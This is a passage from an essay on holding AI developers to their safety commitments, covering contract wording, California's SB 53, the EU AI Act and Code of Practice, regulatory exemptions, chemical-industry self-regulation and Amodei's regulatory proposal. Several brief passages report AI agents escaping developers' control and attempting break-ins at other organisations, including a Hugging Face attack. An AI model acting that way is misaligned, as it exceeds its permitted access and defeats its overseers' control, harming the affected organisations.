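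Notice alone does not excuse a breach of contract, though it may let the hospital limit its losses. Whether there is a breach depends on the contract's exact wording. "Larkfield will follow the testing policy dated 1 January" holds the company to four weeks, whereas "Larkfield will follow its testing policy, as amended from time to time" lets it change the policy and remain in compliance. Since the hospital may struggle to prove its losses from a missing test, the contract should also set in advance the amount Larkfield must pay.

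Other people at risk from the model usually cannot enforce the hospital's contract. A government can bargain on their behalf when a company needs something from it. In October 2025 California allowed OpenAI to restructure after winning concessions that the state's attorney general said would ensure "safety will be prioritized". The agreement was binding and required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). When California sued a year later, the title page of its complaint cited the unfair competition and nuisance laws and did not mention the agreement.

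The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States has more experience with such bargains. By law, its agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The White House could have held the accord to the same standard, but it had not made signing a condition of getting anything the companies needed.

### Why courts seldom enforce vague promises

Two American cases show how much wording matters. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 over conduct that violated the company's published code of ethics. The share price fell, and investors sued. In 2017 a federal appeals court in California rejected their claim because it found that the code was "inherently aspirational" and described how the company's people should behave without guaranteeing that they would.

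Massey Energy, a coal company, told investors it was committed to safety and published accident rates to support the claim. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, investors sued, alleging that the rates were false. A judge let the case go ahead, and it settled for $265 million. Investors could check the accident rates against the company's records, which they could not have done with a commitment to high ethical standards.

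Many AI commitments, including Anthropic's statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" and the goals on its roadmap, are closer to Hewlett-Packard's code. A drafter who wants a promise to be enforceable in court should name an action, a quantity and a date, as in "outside testers will have access to the model for 28 days before release". The company can still have an escape clause, but the clause's conditions should be as specific as the promise.

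### What California's SB 53 adds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, goes further than a ban on deception by requiring large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A developer is large if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The attorney general can act against a large developer that does not follow its framework, even if no customer or investor relied on the framework.

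The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and risks from models the company uses internally. But the company need only describe how it "approaches" each one. SB 53 does not specify where a threshold should lie or how long a test should last. It covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so it would not cover a promise about bias.

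A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The statute does not define "material", set a standard for the justification or give anyone the power to reject it.

SB 53 also bars developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

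Suppose that Larkfield is large enough for the law to apply and that its framework includes the four-week rule. The four departures from the beginning of its story would then have these results:

| What Larkfield does | Result under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Uses an exception written into the framework | It complies |
| Replaces "four weeks" with "an appropriate period" | It complies if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days |
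| Announces a two-week test for one release and leaves the rule in place | It violates its framework, despite the notice |
| Tests for six days and mentions "extensive outside testing" | It violates its framework and has probably made a misleading statement |

Larkfield can therefore lawfully lower its standard for good, but it breaks the law if it openly misses the standard once and then returns to it. Its lawyers would advise it to make the permanent change, and the public would lose the four-week standard altogether. Larkfield can avoid this by writing an escape clause into the framework, with a notice period, limits and an end date. An announced departure would then comply with the framework only if it met those conditions.

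The company also has 30 days after a change to publish it. If Larkfield amends its rule on 1 June, it can release a model on 5 June and publish the amendment on 1 July. By 5 June it must still publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under the framework. An attentive reader might notice the shorter test in that report, but only when the model is released.

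#### Who can enforce it, and for how much

Only California's attorney general can sue for a violation. Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million and had no exemption for good faith, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

A $1 million penalty is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that the law treats as large. In Aster's calculation, concealing a departure was worth 80, perhaps in millions of dollars. Even if the state proved every hidden departure, a single penalty would barely reduce that value. But the attorney general might count several violations, and a public finding that a company broke its word could hurt it more than the penalty.

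The law does more to increase the chance that a broken promise is discovered. It bars a company from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a violation of SB 53 to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe the violation occurred. Since failing to follow the framework is a violation, they can report a broken promise even if nobody is yet in danger. They are not protected if they tell a journalist or an outside evaluator. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

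Companies can redact what they publish for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could check whether a redaction had concealed a departure.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Faster incident reports will not reveal most departures, because a skipped test is not an incident. Illinois's law could make more difference because it will require annual independent audits of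 large developers from 2028, the first such requirement enacted by a state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the auditors examine testing records, a company will find it harder to hide a six-day test.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had noticed Anthropic's missing web commitments, argued that OpenAI had broken the law by not following its own framework. OpenAI had released the model it rated "High" for cybersecurity without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework appeared to require.

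OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said its safety report for the model had clarified the ambiguous wording by limiting the safeguards to models that could also work alone over long periods. It added that its indirect tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had not found that ability in this model.

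The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the world on measures of independent work. It also thought OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and there appears to be no public finding on the complaint. The attorney general's November lawsuit concerns OpenAI's tests and the escaped agents, not this release.

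If the complaint reached a court, a good-faith and reasonable misreading of the framework could excuse a false statement by OpenAI that it had complied. The statute has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, so the court would have to decide what the framework required. It might also consider whether the "clarification" was a material modification, in which case OpenAI should have published the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

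A company could prevent this kind of argument by adding this sentence to its framework: "If a rule has two reasonable meanings, we will follow the stricter one until we amend it." OpenAI would then have had to add the safeguards or openly change its rule.

### One document for the law and another for the public

Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real" if necessary. He expects that any company that did not care about the purpose of risk reports could easily satisfy a requirement for them.

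Having two documents lets a company's lawyers put the promises it is sure to keep in the legal one and leave the ambitious ones in the voluntary one. For example, if Anthropic skipped a Risk Report that it had promised only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, it could argue that it had not violated the framework it wrote for California.

But SB 53 arguably covers the second document too, because the Responsible Scaling Policy could fit the law's definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks. Even if a court disagreed, the ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk would still apply. Anthropic might then go unpunished for skipping a promised report, but it would risk breaking the law if it falsely claimed to have written one.

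METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a document can meet legal requirements without being what its authors would advise. The sample text is based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for AI and partly on SB 53. METR says the sample is not what it would recommend in the absence of regulation, and does not believe the sample would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

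Having both a voluntary policy and a legal framework may still be better than having one document if the company would otherwise delete all its ambitious promises. But readers may assume the law covers both. A company could prevent this by publishing a list of the promises in its voluntary policy that its legal framework leaves out, with a reason for each. Customers and regulators could then see which promises it was unwilling to let a court enforce.

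### Whether companies promise less when the law can hold them to it

A company that fears a lawsuit can comply more carefully or promise less. SB 53 requires it to publish a framework on all ten subjects, so it must promise something, but it can still weaken its promises by replacing "will" with "may".

The fines alone should not scare anyone into doing so. Suppose Larkfield has a one-in-five chance of missing its four-week rule in a given year, and the state would prove the violation half the time. With a $1 million penalty, the expected cost is $100,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. Larkfield's managers might worry more about legal fees, the exposure of embarrassing internal emails and lawsuits from other plaintiffs. Private parties cannot sue under SB 53, but they can cite it in suits brought under other laws. Duball mentions a class action over the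 Hugging Face attack in which the plaintiffs rely on a computer fraud law and cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot blame its agents' autonomy.

The ban on misleading statements could also lead companies to say less about risk. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that companies will avoid talking about catastrophic risk if any statement might count as misleading. This prediction is reasonable but comes with no evidence. The good-faith exemption should reduce the effect, and AI executives continued to discuss catastrophe in 2026.

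Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause is weak evidence for the theory. The decision came less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but Karnofsky had begun pressing for it in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the law, and he gave other reasons. Anthropic had also written a separate document to comply with the law, so it had less need to weaken its main policy for legal reasons.

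xAI and Google DeepMind both weakened their wording before the law existed. Lawyers may have anticipated it, since the bill was already before the legislature, but companies had plenty of commercial reasons to retreat anyway. And the accord is full of "should" even though it has no penalties. Its drafters may have been thinking of the FTC, or may simply have wanted to promise little.

OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction on at least one measure. In August 2026 it asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to break into other organisations' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Its own models had already made such attempts. A legal duty would put OpenAI at less of a competitive disadvantage than a promise it made alone, because its large rivals would have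 to meet it too.

So there is no good evidence yet that enforcement has made AI companies promise less, and the cases so far have too many other explanations. Researchers could test for this effect by counting the firm commitments, such as "we will", and the loose ones in each version of every framework published since 2023. Any weakening caused by enforcement should appear mainly after September 2025, and mainly at companies large enough for SB 53 to cover. Researchers would need to grade the voluntary policies separately from the documents written for the law. Otherwise a company that had moved its ambitious promises from one to the other would appear to have abandoned them.

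## When binding regulation does better, and when it does not

A company can promise to monitor its own models during training, but only binding regulation can make its rivals do the same.

The European Union's AI Act combines binding duties with a voluntary code. Anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must document it. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

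The voluntary part is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose chapter on safety and security describes one way to meet the EU AI Act's extra duties. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Meta refused, but the Act still binds it, so it must show that it complies in some other way.

| | A company's own promise | EU rules for the most advanced models |
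|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that choose to make it | Every developer with such a model on the EU market |
| Who sets the standard | The company | The Act sets the duties, the company proposes how to meet them, and the Commission can disagree |
| Who may grant an exception | The company | The company may replace some listed measures with equivalents, subject to the Commission's later judgement |
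| How fast the rule can change | Overnight | Years for the Act; the Code's lead drafters suggested reviews about every two years |
| What a breach costs | Trust, unless some other law applies | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU rules differ most from a voluntary promise in their coverage and penalties. They differ less than it seems in who sets the standard. Under the Code, a company still defines its own levels of risk, although they must be measurable and at least one must be beyond what its model has reached. The company also decides whether the risk is acceptable, and if it isn't, the company may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model. The Seoul commitments contain a similar undertaking, but under the Code a public authority can demand to see the company's reasoning.

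The Code contains a kind of marginal-risk clause, which exempts a model from the security measures if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This clause is better than most of the companies' own because a developer can test a downloadable model directly instead of guessing at a rival's hidden protections. The exemption covers only security, so the company must keep its other safeguards.

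### Exceptions that an authority grants

Binding rules also have escape clauses, usually called waivers, exemptions or variances. The difference is that the company has to ask.

An aircraft maker that wants an exemption from an American safety rule must normally apply to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at least 120 days before it needs one. It has to explain why the exemption would be in the public interest and would not reduce safety. The FAA usually publishes a summary of the request so that people outside the company can comment before it decides. Boeing applied for a temporary exemption for its 737 MAX 7, whose engine anti-icing system could overheat and damage part of the engine housing. It withdrew the request in January 2024, after a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight and a senator urged the FAA to refuse.

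American workplace law has a rule for cases much like that of Larkfield, the developer whose outside testers were short of staff. An employer that can't meet a new safety standard in time because it lacks qualified people or equipment may apply for a temporary variance. It must have a plan for complying and tell its workers, who can ask for a hearing. The variance lasts up to a year and can be renewed at most twice. Larkfield's voluntary notice could copy these conditions, but not the most important part of the rule, which is that someone outside the company can refuse the request.

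An authority may also approve too many requests under political pressure, or take so long over a reasonable one that a company keeps running a useless test for months. A company that needs to replace a dangerously flawed model tomorrow cannot wait 120 days, so a law would need the same kind of emergency exception as a voluntary promise.

The EU's Code lets a signatory depart from certain listed security measures without waiting for the Commission's view. The signatory must put in place alternatives that achieve the same objectives and justify them in a report on the model.

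### What a signatory reports when it changes its framework

Signatories must keep a safety framework and give every update a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. They must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming the update.

If Larkfield replaced its four-week rule on Monday 1 June, the AI Office would have the new text by 8 June, about three weeks before California's deadline. But Larkfield could still release a model on 5 June. The Code requires a company to confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, but it isn't clear that this applies to later updates. If the Commission said it does, the Code would contain a short notice period.

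The Code treats a single, announced departure more sensibly than California's law does. A signatory must assess at least once a year whether it has followed its framework, and record each departure and the reason for it. It must do this sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its adherence "has been or will be materially undermined". If the problem could recur, the signatory must write a plan to fix it.

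If Larkfield openly tests one model for two weeks instead of four, then returns to four weeks, it breaks its undertaking under the Code to follow its framework but does not automatically commit an offence. The Code is only one way to comply with the Act, and the Commission fines companies for infringing the Act. The Commission would have to decide whether the shorter test left Larkfield without an adequate assessment of the risk. Larkfield therefore has less reason to delete the four-week rule than it would in California.

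The Code's weakness is in who learns of a departure and when. The five-day rule covers the framework and its updates but does not mention the yearly assessment, so the AI Office might have to ask for it. The public may see only a summary of the framework. The Code gives more information than a voluntary notice on a website would to an authority that can act on it, but less to everyone else, so a developer that has signed it should still publish its own notices.

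The Code also limits how long a company's disclosure procedure can delay publication of independent evaluators' findings about a model already on sale. The limit is 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. OpenAI's agreements with its embedded evaluators could adopt the same limit.

### The Commission's powers and its first inquiries

The Commission's powers are meant to escalate, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission can require documents and information, then demand access to a model to evaluate it, and finally require the company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information or refuses access. It must take account of commitments the company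 made under a code of practice when it sets the amount.

These fines are large enough to affect a decision like Aster's, where the penalty for concealment had to exceed 160 if the chance of proof was one in two. If that figure is in millions of euros, a fine of 3% of yearly turnover exceeds it for any company with turnover above about €5.3 billion, though most companies would pay less than the maximum.

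The Commission has not yet used these fines against an AI developer. The first test may come from the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. After meeting its scientific advisers on 9 October, the Commission asked both companies for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. It wants to know how many incidents there were, which ones affected European companies, and how the developers have changed their risk assessments since. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission has sent each company two requests and received their replies on 24 November.

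Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

The companies may have a good defence. The Act exempts some research, and several lawyers think it doesn't apply to models still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during tests, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as one did at Hugging Face. That interpretation leaves a gap in enforcement, because a developer that broke a promise to run internal safety tests might face no questions until it released the model, unless the model escaped first.

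### What happened when the chemical industry policed itself

The Act is too new to show whether enforcement makes AI companies behave better. The chemical industry has a longer record of how companies behave without enforcement.

In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of an American company, and American chemical makers feared strict new laws. Their trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and made participation a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. But they assessed their own progress, and for years the association expelled nobody for falling short.

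Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using legally required US reports on toxic releases. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

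That comparison could mislead if the members' plants were harder to clean up. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for such differences in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covers 1988 to 2001. They estimated that taking part in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the members were roughly four years behind.

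Responsible Care did better on accidents. In a companion study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that it prevented about three accidents a year for every hundred plants, a 69% reduction. The most likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks a company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from toxic smoke falls on the neighbours. If so, the shared code helped companies do what was already in their interest, but did not make them pay to protect other people.

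AI commitments can be sorted in the same way, and regulation adds most where the harm from a broken commitment falls on outsiders. A developer loses a great deal if thieves copy its model's weights, so it has its own reasons to keep a promise to protect them, at least against ordinary thieves. It loses much less if its model gives a little help to someone planning an attack in another country.

#### Whether sanctions made a difference

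Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared the programmes of four trade associations in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003). The forestry programme, which had expelled companies for not complying, attracted companies that were cleaner than their industry's average, while Responsible Care attracted dirtier ones. The threat of expulsion seems to keep out companies that would join only for the reputation, although this evidence doesn't show how much companies improved after joining.

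The chemical association began requiring certification by outside auditors in the 2000s, after the period these studies cover. The studies' results are therefore evidence against promises that nobody checks, and may understate how well promises with embedded evaluators work.

Public enforcement can also strengthen private promises. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American companies that had promised environmental regulators to police themselves. Companies were more likely to follow through if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. For AI, this suggests that regularly inspecting every large developer would strengthen voluntary commitments more than extracting a promise from one company after a scandal.

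### Amodei's proposal

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). For several years Anthropic had asked legislators mainly for transparency. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have required pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He thinks that changed in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview model proved very good at finding ways into computer systems.

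In that June essay, he proposed treating AI models like aircraft. Outside experts would test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that an evaluator could not block a release under that plan.

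His November essay goes further, because it would also let the authorities stop training and internal use. The summaries by Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) give the details of its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company must assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and must disclose serious incidents.
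2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or a private organisation that it licenses, tests the models. If the risk is unacceptable, the government may block a release, internal use or further training, following a set procedure.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company must give outside evaluators access close to an employee's, as banks do with resident supervisors.
4. **A speed limit.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company must wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. The agency could lengthen the wait, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work.
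5. **Pacing the frontier.** The agency sets capability thresholds and the protections that go with them, and blocks the training or use of a model that passes a threshold without them.

The power to block appears in both the testing and pacing principles because the grounds differ. The testing principle requires somebody to find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, while the pacing principle requires only that the company lacks the required protections, even if nobody can point to an imminent danger. This difference matters because Anthropic's own biology tests were often inconclusive.

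The proposed wait is four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has adopted on its own. Suppose a company finishes a more capable model every 90 days. With a 14-day wait, its capabilities researchers would be without the newest model for about a sixth of the time. With a 60-day wait, this would rise to two-thirds, and with a 90-day wait they would always be one model behind. A company that accepted the longer wait alone would quickly fall behind, whereas a law could slow its American rivals by the same amount.

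Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Under his proposal, a company that complied could still be sued for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz supports both points but doubts that the required audits would have much force. Some legislators want much stricter limits. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, and Casar responded to Amodei's essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

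### The case that companies adapt faster

Karnofsky made the best argument for voluntary commitments in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), a month before he joined Anthropic full time. He argued that researchers might need decades to understand AI risks as well as engineers understand the risks of nuclear power. Meanwhile, companies can try a safety policy, notice what goes wrong and improve it, as they would an early version of a product. He warned that premature regulation could be ill-conceived and get in the way, and that even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards might get in the way too.

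The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations has already aged badly. When legislators agreed on it, it applied to a handful of models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter intended the chapter for about five to fifteen developers. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They also thought that the AI Office needed far more staff, including a safety unit of 100 people, and that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

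Anthropic, by contrast, could correct its testing interval at once, but it could remove its pause commitment just as easily. The ability to change rules quickly helps a company fix a mistaken rule, but it also lets the company drop a sound one because it is burdensome, and outsiders often can't tell which has happened.

A legislature can get some of the speed of voluntary commitments without giving companies complete freedom if it puts the duty in the law and leaves thresholds and test methods to an agency or a code, as the EU partly does. The EU's Code also requires methods that are at least "state-of-the-art", so the standard should rise as methods improve, without anyone amending the text. But the term is vague, and a company and the AI Office may disagree about what it requires.

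### The case that regulation protects incumbents

Many opponents of Amodei's plan think it would mainly help Anthropic. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the company in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that suit it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that laboratories with large legal teams will write the rules and keep others out. He adds that the regulator would be a single point of failure, and that Amodei says a lot about how to control AI but doesn't address how to control the officials who could switch it off (Freedom Bunker).

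The worry about cost is that regulation can take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If testing and audits cost $5 million a year, they take 0.01% of revenue at a company that brings in $50 billion and 10% at one that brings in $50 million. Amodei answers that his rules apply only to frontier companies. Hot Air published the reply that sample legislation from Anthropic defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use and a tenth of California's threshold.

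That would be a serious flaw if computing power were the only test. But Anthropic's published framework from June also has a financial test, which a developer can meet by earning more than $500 million from AI, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A small company that passed only the computing threshold would normally not be covered. A drafter should put the financial test in the bill itself and let the agency raise the computing threshold as models grow.

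Hot Air also objects that the organisations able to do the audits have close ties to Anthropic's founders and funders. Government licensing of evaluators could help, since an agency could refuse one with a conflict of interest, which nobody can do when each company chooses its own. Le Pogam's complaint about officials is harder to answer. An agency with a bad test could pass every company's dangerous models or hold up every company's safe ones, whereas a company that misjudges its own model makes only one mistake. Amodei's June essay proposes letting an agency block models only for the four named dangers and adding protections against favouritism, but the essay does not specify the protections.

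The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture. According to UA.News, he argues that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and largely distrust the companies. After a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked in October, one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. Public argument seems to have constrained the company in that case, although this depended on the leak.

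### How a weak rule can lower safety

A well-intentioned, honestly enforced rule can still make products less safe if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how, using a game between a company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, perhaps into software for hospitals. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. The model-maker works on safety first, and the specialist then makes further improvements.

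To illustrate the mechanism with a simple version and invented numbers, suppose revenue is twice the final level of safety, each company receives half the revenue, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

| Rule | Model-maker adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Model-maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
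| Model-maker must reach 1, specialist must reach 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A minimum safety level of 0.8 makes the product less safe than the 1.0 it would have reached without the rule. The model-maker knows that the specialist has to reach 0.8 whatever happens, so it stops working on safety, saves the cost and still collects its half of the revenue. The specialist does all the safety work and stops at 0.8. A stricter minimum of 1.1 would make the product safer than it would be with no minimum, but it would leave the specialist with almost no profit.

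In the paper, the companies also bargain over how to share the revenue. Weak rules that apply only to specialists still backfire in a wide range of cases, as long as, without regulation, the model-maker would have invested something in safety and the specialist would have made a profit.

Rules that bind both companies have the opposite effect. Without them, each company pays the full cost of the safety it adds but gets only half the revenue, so both do too little. When the law makes both do more, each gains from the other's effort, and both have higher profits and a safer product. Neither would voluntarily do more first, because the other could then take its half of the gain without spending anything.

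This game has no rival laboratories, and it assumes that customers can recognise safety and that nobody breaks the rules. The example of Aster, Birch and Cedar shows how a law affects competitors. Each gained 7 by skipping its tests, whatever the others did, but each lost 15 when all three skipped. If the expected fine for each skipped test were 10, each would do better by testing, so all three would test, pay no fines and be 15 better off. An expected fine of 5 would be worse than none, because each would still gain 2 by skipping, so all three would skip and each would lose 20 instead of 15.

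Suppose Cedar is in a country where the law doesn't apply. Aster and Birch would still be better off than if nobody tested, unless Cedar took too many of their customers. Hot Air raises this objection about China, where laboratories published the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026. Amodei himself says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports to preserve it.

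A government can reduce the problem by regulating what companies sell in its market as well as what they build on its territory. The EU's rules already cover a Chinese or American developer that offers its model to Europeans. To compete for Aster's European customers, Cedar would have to meet the same duties as Aster. The EU would have much less influence over a model that Cedar trained and used only at home.
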